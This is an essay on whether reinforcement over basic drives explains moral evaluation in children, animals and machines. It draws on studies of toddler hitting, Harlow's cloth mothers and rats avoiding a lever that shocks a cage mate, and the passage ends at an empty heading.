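# Moral evaluation as reinforcement over basic drives, in people and in machines

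## Feedback, drives and reward, and the claim to be tested

According to the feedback account of moral evaluation, people learn to judge acts right or wrong through reward and punishment. The rewards come from a few unlearned drives, such as hunger, fear of pain and distress at another person's distress, and learning spreads value from those rewards to things, acts, persons and rules. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine each proposed a version in the twentieth century. The account also bears on machines, because engineers already train AI systems by reward. If reward made people moral, a machine that learns in the same way might become moral too, or it might only learn to behave acceptably.

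### A child who hits

An eighteen-month-old boy hits his sister. She cries, and their mother holds his arm, says "no" and looks angry. By the age of three or four, he says that hitting is wrong, and he means more than that it gets him into trouble. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* surveys interview studies in which preschoolers judged hitting more severely than wearing pyjamas to school, and thought it wrong whatever people in authority demanded. The boy now hits less often and believes that hitting is wrong. The tears and the scolding came before both changes, but it remains to be asked how much of either they caused.

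Many toddlers hit, though few do it often. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a longitudinal study, cites a survey of 572 families in Québec in which parents reported that 15% of 17-month-olds hit other people and that fewer than 1% did so often. Observers see more hitting than parents report. Across five observational studies with 323 toddlers, half hit or pushed other children, at a mean rate of 1.6 acts an hour.

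Falling off a couch hurts a toddler and makes him wary of couches, but when he hits his sister, only she feels the pain. In *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) argues that children therefore depend on social signals to learn that hurting others is wrong. To find out which signals mothers send, Dahl's observers filmed 26 families in the western United States at home for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. They recorded 1,861 occasions on which a mother stopped or criticised something the child was doing. Only 120 of these concerned harm to a parent, a sibling or a pet, about one for every hour and a half of filming. The rest concerned danger to the child or mess and inconvenience.

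| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Mess or inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mother's interventions that were physical | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Share of her commands that were direct ("Don't hit") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother comforted or softened when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Mother compromised or gave way | 2.5% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

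Mothers were firmest about harm to others. The severity of the possible injuries does not explain this, because coders rated the possible harm higher in the dangerous situations (2.94 on a five-point scale) than in those involving harm to others (2.05). The children also complied most readily when the issue was harm to others, even when Dahl left out every situation in which the mother used physical force. That fits the feedback account. But a child can stop when told without judging that hitting is wrong, and Dahl did not follow the children to the age of three to see whether those with firmer mothers reached that judgement sooner. When mothers gave a reason for stopping a child from hurting someone, they mentioned the harm to the other person 63% of the time, so the child got information as well as an unpleasant reaction.

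The same problem arises with unprovoked hitting, which Dahl studied in *Infants' Unprovoked Acts of Force Toward Others* (2015). Unprovoked hits became less frequent from about eighteen months. A digest in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests several possible reasons. Toddlers may learn that their hits hurt, they may grow more sensitive to distress, or the negative reactions of parents and siblings, which unprovoked hits were especially likely to draw, may teach them to stop. Only the last of these explanations involves punishment. Toddlers who learn that hits hurt are learning a fact, and a growing sensitivity to distress could be a drive maturing on its own. All of these explanations predict that hitting declines, so the decline alone cannot show which is right.

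Infants do at least respond to disapproval early enough for it to matter. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe an experiment in which twelve-month-olds played less with an unfamiliar toy when their caregiver looked disgusted than when the caregiver looked neutral. A happy look did not make them play with it more. The look was a reaction to the toy, not to anything the infant had done, so it may have worked as a warning rather than a punishment.

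### Feedback with and without learning

Feedback occurs when the effect of a system's action changes what that system does next. The usual example is a thermostat. When a room cools, the thermostat switches on the heater, and the resulting warmth causes the thermostat to switch it off. With the switch wired backwards, the same feedback drives the temperature further from where it started.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), treated organisms in the same terms in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An organism has what Ashby called essential variables, quantities such as blood sugar that must stay within certain limits for it to survive. When blood sugar runs low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and appetite rises so that the animal eats. When it runs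 high, insulin makes the liver take glucose out of the blood. For Ashby, the general problem was to find a regulator that keeps the essential variables within their acceptable range, given the environment and the disturbances that come through it.

A regulator that works by feedback corrects errors only after they have begun. The thermostat in a water bath responds once the water starts to cool, not when someone walks up with a cold flask. Ashby showed that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the temperature, the less information it receives about disturbances. It needs small errors in order to prevent large ones. Parents' correction of hitting is somewhat similar. They can put a gate across the stairs, but they cannot keep a child away from everyone he might hit. In the homes Dahl studied, the child had already completed at least one act before the mother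 stepped in on 33% of the occasions that involved harm to others, compared with 7% for danger and 10% for mess.

Ashby left aside the question of where a regulator's goal comes from. Goals vary, since a cat must keep dry but a fish must keep wet, and a room must be hot for incubating but cold for refrigerating. He assumed throughout that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal". A thermostat's circuit does not determine whether twenty degrees is a good temperature for the room, and anyone who hopes to derive an account of what is good from an account of feedback will have to address this problem.

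A thermostat also never learns. It responds to a cold room on its thousandth day as it did on its first. Animals use feedback to change how they respond. A kitten that has never seen a fire may paw at the flames and get burned, or sit too far away and stay cold. An experienced cat settles at the distance that keeps its skin warm, and moves as the fire grows or dies down. It has learned to regulate its skin temperature much as a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room.

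### Drives and rewards

The burn changes the kitten's later behavior because burns hurt, and the kitten did not have to learn that they hurt. A *drive* is an unlearned mechanism that makes some conditions rewarding and others punishing. Hunger is a drive, and the pain of seeing a friend suffer would be another if people do not have to learn it.

*Reward* is the internal signal, positive or negative, that changes what a learner tends to do. It is distinct from the food or praise that causes it. The same bowl of food produces a large reward in a hungry dog and little or none in a dog that has just eaten. *Reinforcement* is the strengthening or weakening of a tendency by the reward that follows it, though many psychologists use the word only for strengthening and call the weakening punishment. A *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward each situation or act produces. An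 animal's drives, shaped by natural selection, embody this rule. For a machine, an engineer writes the rule or trains another program to compute the reward.

Reward is internal, so an observer cannot tell from an event alone whether it was rewarding. One boy may find a scolding painful, while another who gets little attention may find it mildly pleasant and hit again to get more. This leaves the feedback account open to the objection that it explains nothing. If a theorist's only evidence that the scolding was punishing is that the boy stopped hitting, the theorist cannot then explain why he stopped by saying that the scolding was punishing. The account does explain something when researchers can identify the drive independently, for instance by showing that infants find a thing unpleasant before any training, and can then predict what the infants will learn.

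### How a value grows

A *learned value* is a learner's stored estimate of how much reward a thing, act or situation leads to. Write V for the estimate and r for the reward that actually arrives. After each trial the learner updates the estimate:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

The term in brackets is the error, the gap between the reward received and the reward the learner expected. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate, the share of the gap that the learner closes each time. Suppose a = 0.5, the reward is always 1, and the learner starts out expecting no reward, so V = 0.

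- Trial 1: V = 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5
- Trial 2: V = 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75
- Trial 3: V = 0.75 + 0.5(1 − 0.75) = 0.875

Each trial halves the remaining gap, so after n trials V = 1 − 0.5ⁿ. As the learner comes to expect the reward, each trial raises V by less.

The rule also covers unlearning. In the 1890s the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave ducklings a tin of water every morning at nine. On the sixth morning he put the tin out dry. The ducklings ran to it and made drinking and washing movements for about ten minutes. The next day they tried again but soon gave up, and the day after that they waddled up to the dry tin and left. With a = 0.5, five wet mornings would raise V from 0 to about 0.97, and two dry ones would lower it to about 0.24. Nobody measured the ducklings' learning rate, so these figures show only the shape of the decline.

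Suppose the boy who hits always gets the toy he wants, worth +1, and is scolded half the time, worth −1.5. His average reward is +0.25, and V will fluctuate around that figure, so hitting still benefits him on average. If he is scolded every time, each hit yields −0.5 and V falls below zero. On these numbers, a parent's consistency matters as well as severity, which would make it somewhat important that the mothers Dahl studied so rarely gave in over harm to others.

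So far, the reward has come immediately after the act. Sutton (1988) analysed temporal-difference learning, a family of methods for predicting outcomes that come later. The earliest well-known use was in Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one. In the simplest case, the learner replaces r in the rule with the value of the next situation, so value passes back to the situation before it. If a scolding already has a value of −0.875 for the boy, and his mother's frown always comes just before it, then with a = 0.5 the value of the frown drops from 0 to about −0.44 the next time, even though a frown by itself had never troubled him. The standard textbook on the methods that grew from such rules is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

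### Habit and planning

A man drives to work over the same bridge every day. One morning he hears on the radio that it is closed. If habit guides him, he turns towards the bridge anyway, because hundreds of easy mornings have given that turn a high value. The value will fall only after he has reached the barrier a few times. If he plans, he works out that the turn now leads to a barrier and takes another road at once.

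Habit learning stores a value for the act itself, without any model of its results. Planning predicts the results of each act and chooses by their value. Computer scientists call the first model-free and the second model-based. The textbook chapter *Model-Free Methods* explains that a model-free program does not have to represent how the world changes from one state to the next or which rewards it will meet there, which makes the approach particularly attractive for problems with many dimensions. The driver at the barrier shows the drawback of learning without a model.

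What the boy has learned depends on whether he acts from habit or plans. Suppose a friend holds up a cushion and asks him to punch it. A boy with only a habit may hang back, because punching has a low value for him whether or not anybody will cry. A boy who plans sees that no one will get hurt and punches it. Both would leave their sisters alone, so a parent who saw only that would think they had learned the same lesson.

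Developers of language models use reward in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then use that prediction as the reward and adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

### Two kinds of naturalism

People who call morality natural may mean one of two things. *Explanatory naturalism* is the view that natural causes, such as drives, learning and upbringing, explain why people judge and act morally as they do. *Ethical naturalism* is the view that moral facts are themselves natural facts. Some ethical naturalists define goodness, for example as pleasure or human flourishing. Others, including Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon, hold that goodness is part of the natural world and that inquiry can discover its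 nature even if no definition captures it.

A person may accept explanatory naturalism and reject ethical naturalism. Schooling explains why a child believes that seven and five make twelve, but the sum is not a fact about schooling. G. E. Moore, whose open question argument is the best-known attack on ethical naturalism, could have accepted all of Dahl's findings and still rejected ethical naturalism. A moral nihilist, who thinks there are no moral facts, could also accept the findings, and may welcome a causal explanation of why people believe in such facts. Ethical naturalism does not require the feedback account either. Someone may hold that goodness is pleasure and doubt that reinforcement had much to do with how people formed their moral views.

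### The account in six steps

The feedback account, with two claims that people often attach to it, runs as follows.

1. Drives supply reward.
2. Learning spreads value from rewards to other things.
3. Some drives concern other people: how they fare, or what they feel about oneself.
4. Moral evaluations are values that people learn in this way.
5. This process also fixes what is good.
6. A machine with the same process would evaluate and act morally.

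Steps (1) to (4) are claims about causes, and together they make up the account itself. Step (4) is the most likely to be wrong, because a learned value is an estimate of reward to the learner, whereas moral evaluation means judging an act from a standpoint that is not merely the judge's own. The boy who thinks hitting is wrong whatever the grown-ups demand has at least the beginnings of such a standpoint, and a defender of (4) has to show how a store of expected rewards could amount to one.

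Many people who accept steps (1) to (4) reject (5) and (6), which go beyond them. Step (5) requires more than ethical naturalism, since a philosopher can think goodness is a natural property and still deny that reinforcement determines which things are good. Step (6) requires the further premise that a moral agent needs nothing else. Someone who thinks a moral agent must feel something, or must refrain from hitting because it hurts the other person, can accept the whole causal account of the boy and still doubt that the same learning rule would make a machine moral.

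## How things come to be valued for their own sake

In step (2) of the feedback account, learning spreads value from rewards to other things. This easily explains how someone could value honesty as a means. A shopkeeper who loses customers whenever she cheats them learns to give the right change. But some people seem to value honesty for itself, like a man who runs after a stranger on an empty platform to return the banknote she dropped. A defender of step (2) has to explain how learning leads from a newborn's rewards, which are milk, warmth and relief from pain, to valuing honesty for itself.

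### Association, from Hartley to Quine

The English physician David Hartley tried to explain how things come to be valued for their own sake in *Observations on Man* (1749). He argued that experiences that often occur together become associated, so that one comes to bring on the feelings that belonged to the other. *David Hartley*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his seven classes of pleasure and pain. Sensation comes first, and from it grow the pleasures of imagination, ambition, self-interest, sympathy, "theopathy" (feelings about God) and finally the moral sense. The later classes also change the earlier ones. For example, a child who enjoys looking into ponds may come to want a book about pond life, and after reading it she sees more in the pond.

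Hartley called the moral sense "the sum total of all the rest". But he did not think association always led to virtue. In one of his examples, a frightened child raises a hand to ward off a blow. Through a series of transfers, the gesture becomes the blow he deals to a helpless child when he is an angry adult.

Some of Hartley's contemporaries thought the moral sense was an instinct. He challenged them to produce moral judgements that arise without any earlier associations, and added that associations can form so early, and repeat so often, that they look like instincts. This challenge is almost impossible to meet, because anyone old enough to express a moral judgement has had years to form associations, so his opponents' failure to produce an example is only weak evidence for Hartley's view.

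The idea passed to James Mill, who argued in the chapter *The Acts of Our Fellow-Creatures* that nothing else causes us as much pleasure and pain as our own and other people's actions, so we come to feel strongly about the actions themselves. His son John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wanted to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, but opponents could object that people also desire virtue. He answered with the example of money. Coins are originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because their worth lies in what they buy. Yet some people come to want money more than anything they could buy with it, and keep wanting it as their other desires fade. Mill thought virtue could change in the same way from a means to happiness into a part of it.

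At most, the miser's pleasure in owning his coins is part of his happiness, not the coins themselves. Mill accepted something close to this about virtue. He held that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because they feel pleasure in having it, pain in lacking it, or both. On this view, a virtue such as honesty has become a new source of reward.

But Mill also gave a different answer. He admitted that a firmly virtuous person carries out his purposes without thinking of the pleasure, even when the pleasure has dwindled or the pain outweighs it. Mill attributed this to habit. He called the will "the child of desire" and said it leaves desire's control only to come under that of habit. On this account, honesty continues without any reward. The two answers predict different behavior. If honesty has become rewarding, an honest woman should look for new ways to be honest, but if it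 is a habit, she should mostly repeat what she has done before.

Skinner, who also equated good things with reinforcing ones, used the term "conditioned reinforcer" for anything that becomes rewarding through its link with earlier rewards. For a pigeon, the click of a food dispenser can become a conditioned reinforcer. Money is a particularly strong one because people have exchanged it for so many things that they nearly always need at least one of them. Quine (1978) applied the idea to moral training in *On the Nature of Moral Values*. He argued that people first behave well as a means to other things, and through association come to value good behavior as an end.

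### What water is worth to a thirsty animal

None of these writers explained how much reward a thing should yield or why. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, two theoretical neuroscientists, proposed an answer for bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the body as having a set point for each quantity that it regulates, such as temperature, glucose or water. Let D measure how far the body is from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces D:

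r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin use the word "drive" for D, rather than for the mechanism that makes a fall in D rewarding. In their general formula, D is the m-th root of the sum of the deviations, each raised to the power n, where n > m > 1. If n = 4 and m = 2, and the animal lacks only water, D is the square of the shortfall. Suppose the set point is 10 units of water, the animal has 4, and each drink adds 2.

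| Drink | Water before | Water after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same drink is less rewarding each time, and past the set point it is punishing. Other needs also affect the reward. If the animal is also 6 units short of food, the first drink lowers D from about 50.9 to about 39.4, so the reward is only about 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behavior and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

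It might seem that an animal could collect endless reward by making itself thirsty and then drinking. The formula rules this out. Going from 10 units back down to 4 costs 36, which is exactly what the three drinks earned. Now suppose that the animal discounts the future, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its size, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each value of D then enters the total twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the terms collect into:

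total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting distance, D₀. It can raise its total reward only by keeping later distances small, so the behavior that earns the most reward is also the behavior that best protects the body. Keramati and Gutkin prove the corresponding result for continuous time. The result helps the feedback account by explaining why animals should have rewards at all, but it also raises a problem. If bodily set points supplied every reward, honesty could have value only as a means of meeting needs such as food, water and warmth.

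### How value reaches the bell

Suppose a farmer rings a bell each morning, walks out with a bucket and gives a goat one drink. The goat is always equally thirsty and the drink is always worth 20. The goat updates the value of the bucket toward the reward that follows, and the value of the bell toward the current value of the bucket, both with a learning rate of 0.5. From the fifth day the well is dry and the bucket is empty.

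| Day | Water? | Value of bucket | Value of bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Yes | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 | Yes | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| 5 | No | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| 6 | No | 4.7 | 12.8 |
| 7 | No | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| 8 | No | 1.2 | 5.5 |

By the fourth day the bell is worth more than half as much as the drink, though the bell itself does nothing for thirst. Its value rises even on the first dry morning, because the goat hears the bell before it finds the bucket empty. The bell eventually loses its value too, but with these numbers a more distant sign of reward outlasts a nearer one. This may be part of why people cling to things that no longer serve their original purpose.

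Real animals learn from cues in roughly this way, even when the response is inside the body. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day the animals' temperature dropped significantly. Over eight days the drop disappeared, because the animals had begun to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. After four sessions without ethanol, the response had weakened.

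Honesty is more abstract than a bell, since honest acts such as telling a customer about a faulty brake and returning a banknote look very different. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2016) proposes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that people then value these concepts for their own sake. He cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by reward. Researchers found that its internal representation of Space Invaders placed some screens that looked different but had similar expected scores close together, and some that looked alike but had different expected scores far apart. A child could similarly come to group acts that look different but draw the same reaction. However, the program's groupings still served to predict its score, so the example supports Sotala's claim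 about how the concepts form, but not his claim that people come to value them for their own sake.

A value that depends on a bodily need should also change as that need changes. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but Sotala reports that rats that lack salt begin to want it before they have tasted it in that condition, so they must be adjusting what they learned earlier to their present state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to cover such adjustments. The value people place on honesty does not seem to change in this way. People are not noticeably more willing to lie after a good meal, so if honesty did get its value from bodily need, it no longer depends on that need.

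### Promises that never pay

The table with the goat also contains the main objection to step (2). A learned value should fade once it stops predicting reward, as it did for Lloyd Morgan's ducklings when he left their tin dry. Yet people keep promises that bring them no reward. Suppose Ruth promises a dying neighbour to look after his roses. Nobody else knows about the promise, and she dislikes gardening, but she spends an afternoon on the roses every month for twenty years. Even if she learns very slowly, with a learning rate of 0.01, and even if we ignore the afternoons she gives up, 240 unrewarded visits would leave the act with 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, of its original value.

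Ruth knows that keeping her promise about the roses will not be rewarded, so a learner who can plan would break it and keep the promises that are. A defender of the feedback account may say that she has learned the value of keeping promises in general. If nine promises in ten bring her a reward of 1 and the tenth brings −1, keeping promises is worth 0.8 on average, and that could be enough to make her keep the unrewarded ones too. This explanation would work only if she could not tell which promises are rewarded.

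Prohibitions are easier to explain. A woman who never lies never finds out which lies would have gone unpunished, so her aversion to lying has no chance to fade. Sotala describes a similar pattern in people who fear snakes. Someone who turns down invitations to the zoo may become anxious about any occasion where he might be invited, and the fear spreads because he never tests it. If honesty worked this way, getting away with one lie should make the next easier, which may well be true of many people. But this does not explain Ruth's case, because she goes to the roses every month and gets nothing for it each time.

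The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought it was normal for a motive to outlive the need from which it grew. He called this functional autonomy. In his example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. This surely happens, but calling the banker's longing autonomous doesn't explain it without some account of what keeps it going.

Mill's account was habit, and he thought people should cultivate a habitual will to do right because others need to rely on them. Habit explains some cases. A retired postman, for example, may keep waking at five for years. But Ruth does more than repeat an act. When the council bans hosepipes, she carries out her bathwater, and when greenfly appear, she reads up on them. Her aim is the health of the roses and she plans for it, so a habit of watering cannot fully explain what she does.

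### Rewards beyond the body

Perhaps Ruth's reward never stopped. People may have innate drives unrelated to hunger or thirst, and if one of these rewards her for keeping her word, we wouldn't expect her to stop valuing it.

Even drinking depends on more than the body's need for water. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it sent the same amount straight into the stomach through a tube. Both groups stopped pressing the green key. The first group switched to the yellow key and used it until they had drunk enough. The second group showed no interest in it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

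Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain computes the reward before the body recovers, using an estimate from taste and other sensations of how much good the water will do. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories, since the brain would overestimate what it will do for them. Alternatively, sweetness may be rewarding in itself, whether or not the brain estimates calories. Either way, animals can find something rewarding that does nothing to meet their need for calories.

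Evolution gives a reason to expect other kinds of drives. No animal can observe how many descendants its acts will eventually leave it, so natural selection can only favour rewards that happen to lead to more descendants. Sotala draws here on Satinder Singh and colleagues, who define the best reward function as the one that leads to the greatest reproductive success on average across the environments an animal may face. Such a function need not be limited to food, water and temperature. In a species that depends on cooperation, it might also reward helping a friend or winning approval.

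This is a strong reply, but it changes the claim, because honesty would no longer get its value from bodily need alone. The extra drives would also need independent evidence. A drive to keep promises would not explain why Ruth kept hers if her keeping them were the only evidence for the drive.

Another reply is that thoughts can be rewarding. Ruth walks home thinking that she has kept her word, and the thought pleases her. Mill had this in mind when he wrote of the pleasure of being conscious of one's virtue. Keramati and Gutkin's work makes the reply more plausible, since a reward that depends on an estimate can arrive without any change in the body. But we still need to explain why the thought pleases her. If Ruth learned to like it only because praise once followed, its value should fade as the bell's did.

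The thought and the act can't sustain each other's value either. Suppose that keeping a promise leads to the pleasant thought, and the thought leads her to keep the next promise, with no other reward. With γ = 0.9, the value of each settles at 0.9 times the value of the other. The value of the act must then equal 0.81 times itself, so it must be zero. For the pleasure to last, some unlearned drive has to respond to the thought, perhaps one concerned with what other people would feel about her if they knew.

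The standard learning rule can make honesty valuable as a sign of reward, even very distant reward, but it leaves the reward function unchanged. For Mill's miser, though, money seems to have become rewarding in itself, which the rule does not explain. Skinner thought this could happen, and that money or attention could keep reinforcing people long after the primary rewards had stopped accompanying them. If he was right, learning sometimes changes the reward function itself, and the feedback account needs a further rule for when this happens. Without one, the account works best if honesty draws on a drive that was there from the start.

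### The raccoon and the coins

Two of Skinner's former students, Keller and Marian Breland, found that instinct can disrupt behavior taught by reward. In 1943 they founded a business that trained animals this way for shows and advertisements. They taught raccoons to drop coins into a bank, but as the rewards came less often, the raccoons began to dip the coins in and out of the slot and rub them between their paws, much as raccoons wash food in a stream. Pigs that had learned to put wooden coins in a piggy bank started dropping them in the dirt, pushing them with their snouts and tossing them, as pigs do when they dig for food. The Brelands called this instinctive drift and described it as "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory".

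That verdict is too strong. After the coins had come before food many times, the animals began to treat them like food, as we would expect if the coins had taken on some of food's value. Learning may have made the coins attractive, while instinct determined what the animals did with them. The drift is still evidence against the view that reward can attach any behavior to any object equally well. The pigs gave up an act that earned food for one that earned nothing. The raccoons had no trouble learning to put a basketball in a basket, but a basketball is too big to wash and handling it requires a different posture.

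Some rules may likewise be easier to teach children than others. Given the Brelands' experience with animals, it is risky to assume that moral training succeeds because of the training alone. A parent who teaches a child not to hit may be helped by a disposition the child already had, just as the Brelands used chickens' own tendency to scratch to make them "dance." We can't conclude from the Brelands' animals that honesty is one of the easier rules to teach, since washing and rooting are ways of handling food, not moral behavior.

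### Liking and appraising

So far, valuing something has meant finding it rewarding or expecting reward from it. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that valuing also involves judgment. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he distinguished prizing, which is liking or cherishing something, from appraising, which is judging its worth by what it takes to get it and what follows from having it. A person may prize a cigarette but appraise smoking it as a bad idea. Hugh McDonald points out that some of Dewey's texts seem to identify value with desire or interest, but that Dewey ultimately rejects this view while still giving desire and interest a part in forming values.

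Dewey also denied that people first fix their ends and then look for means. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's tale of villagers who discovered roast pork when a house burned down with pigs inside, and then burned down a house whenever they wanted more. The villagers go wrong by treating the value of roast pork as independent of what they destroy to get it. Once they take the lost houses into account, they have reason to change their goal, either to pork cooked without burning down a house or to a different meal.

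Some of this is ordinary reinforcement. A villager who shivers through a winter without a roof will value burning houses less. A villager who plans ahead could predict the cold before lighting the fire. In both cases, the reward function stays the same and only his estimates of what his acts will bring improve. Keramati and Gutkin's animals likewise learn how to reach their set points without evaluating the set points themselves.

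Appraisal can go further. Suppose Ruth learns that the neighbour planted the roses for his daughter, who now owns the house and would like to replace them with a vegetable patch. Ruth concludes that she owed her neighbour some care for what he loved, and that after his death this means helping his daughter. She digs up the roses. She learned the result of what she was doing and it changed what she did next, so this is feedback in the ordinary sense, but nothing punished her for tending the roses or rewarded her for digging them up. She changed her mind because of what she found out about the daughter and about the purpose of her promise.

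A defender of the feedback account can answer that Ruth must already have valued the daughter's happiness, or the discovery would not have affected her. That may be so, in which case appraisal works on values that reinforcement has supplied. But the daughter's vegetables will not feed Ruth, so the defender still has to explain why another person's happiness matters to her.

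## Caring about others and about their approval

Concern for other people, such as Ruth's for her neighbour's daughter, could be a value that people learn out of bodily needs, since other people feed us and keep us warm. Or it could come from drives of its own, as step (3) claims. A defender of step (3) has to say what those drives are and give some reason to think that they are not learned.

### The cloth mother and the wire mother

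In the 1950s most psychologists thought that babies came to love their mothers because mothers relieved their hunger, thirst and pain. The American psychologist Harry Harlow argued in *The Nature of Love* (1958) that this could not be the whole explanation, because values that animals learn from food fade fairly quickly once the food stops, whereas love for a mother can last for life and extend to other people.

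Harlow's laboratory had taken more than 60 infant macaques from their mothers within hours of birth and raised them on bottles. The infants clung to the gauze diapers that covered their cage floors, and threw tantrums when the staff took the diapers away to replace them. To find out whether touch mattered more than milk, Harlow built two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were warm, and either could supply milk. Eight newborn monkeys lived with both mothers, but four got their milk from the cloth one and four from the wire one.

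The monkeys that fed from the wire mother spent less time on her as they got older and more time on the cloth mother, who never fed them. If attachment came from food, they should have grown attached to the wire mother, because she came before every meal. The preference for cloth lasted through 165 days of testing. Wire was not bad for their bodies, since infants raised with only a wire mother drank as much milk and gained as much weight as infants raised with only a cloth one.

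The same preference appeared when the infants were afraid. When Harlow frightened them with a moving toy bear, they ran to the cloth mother, whichever figure had fed them. In a strange room they clutched her, then began to explore, returning to her between trips. Without her they often froze, crouched, rocked and sucked, and the wire mother did not comfort them. In another test, the monkeys could open a door to look at something outside their box. They opened it about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another infant monkey, but no more often to see the wire mother than to see an empty box.

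So touch is rewarding in itself, and attachment does not come from hunger. Learning may still have played a part by spreading value from the soft cloth to the figure covered in it. Monkeys raised without either figure showed no preference between them in the looking test, which suggests that attachment needs some experience. Harlow also found that the infants still sought out the cloth mother six months after being separated from her. But they could cling to her again in many of the tests, which weakens the evidence that the attachment outlasts its reward.

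A monkey that clings to a cloth figure wants something from it. The figure has no feelings, so Harlow's experiment could not show whether the infants cared about another's welfare. Testing that requires a case where one animal is averse to another's suffering.

### The rat in the next compartment

*Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case. (A negative reinforcer is something unpleasant that an animal will act to end or avoid.) A rat could press either of two levers for one sucrose pellet. Once it had shown which lever it preferred, the experimenters made each press of that lever also give a one-second shock to a second rat behind a perforated transparent wall. Over the next three days the first rat made 60 free choices. It also had to press each lever twice at the start of each day, which ensured that it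 found out what its preferred lever did.

Nine of the 24 rats (38%) switched away from the lever more than chance would explain, cutting their use of it by 25% to 80%. Six sometimes refused to press either lever, and one of them passed up 32 pellets.

| What happened | Rats | Rats that clearly switched |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocked a cage mate | 24 | 9 |
| No lever shocked anyone | 14 | 1 |
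| Cage mate got shocks whichever lever the rat pressed | 8 | 0 |
| Preferred lever shocked a stranger | 12 | 2 |
| Shock lever paid two pellets, the other one | 7 | 3 |
| Shock lever paid three pellets, the other one | 11 | 0 |
| Preferred lever shocked a cage mate, but the presser had never felt a shock | 14 | 2 |

In the third row, which matters most, the cage mates got the same sequences of shocks that the strongest switchers had delivered, and showed about as much distress, yet none of the rats switched. Seeing and hearing a neighbour suffer put rats off a lever only when pressing it caused the suffering, which is how a punishment for an act should work. Three pellets for the shock lever against one for the other were enough to overcome the aversion. Another group of 21 rats had about 480 extra training trials before the shocks began, and showed no clear switching. We would expect this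 if the extra practice had turned the choice into a habit.

The experimenters then silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that is active when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. They injected 11 rats with muscimol, a drug that quiets neurons, and 12 with salt water. The drugged rats switched significantly less. They still froze at the shocks and collected their food as promptly as the others, so the drug had not simply made them sluggish. But the drug was active throughout the sessions, so it is unclear whether the region matters for feeling the neighbour's distress, for learning which lever causes it, or for acting on that knowledge.

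Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had already found neurons in that region that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat get a shock. Most of them did not respond to a sound that the rat had learned to fear, so they do not react to every sign of danger. They may still do something other than share pain. *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* suggests that some of them direct attention to anything striking, which would include another rat getting a shock.

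Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues do not claim that the rats were altruistic. Rats will also switch levers to avoid loud noises and bright lights, and a squealing neighbour may be unpleasant in much the same way, or may also make a rat fear for itself. The last row of the table suggests that the aversion may be learned. In the main experiment, every rat had already received four shocks in the compartment where its neighbour would later sit. It may have learned to connect the sounds and movements of a rat in pain with its own pain, much as Hartley would have expected. The experimenters advise caution about the comparison in that row because the statistical evidence is weak. Still, the study is better evidence that another's distress can punish an act than that this effect is innate.

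### Four social rewards

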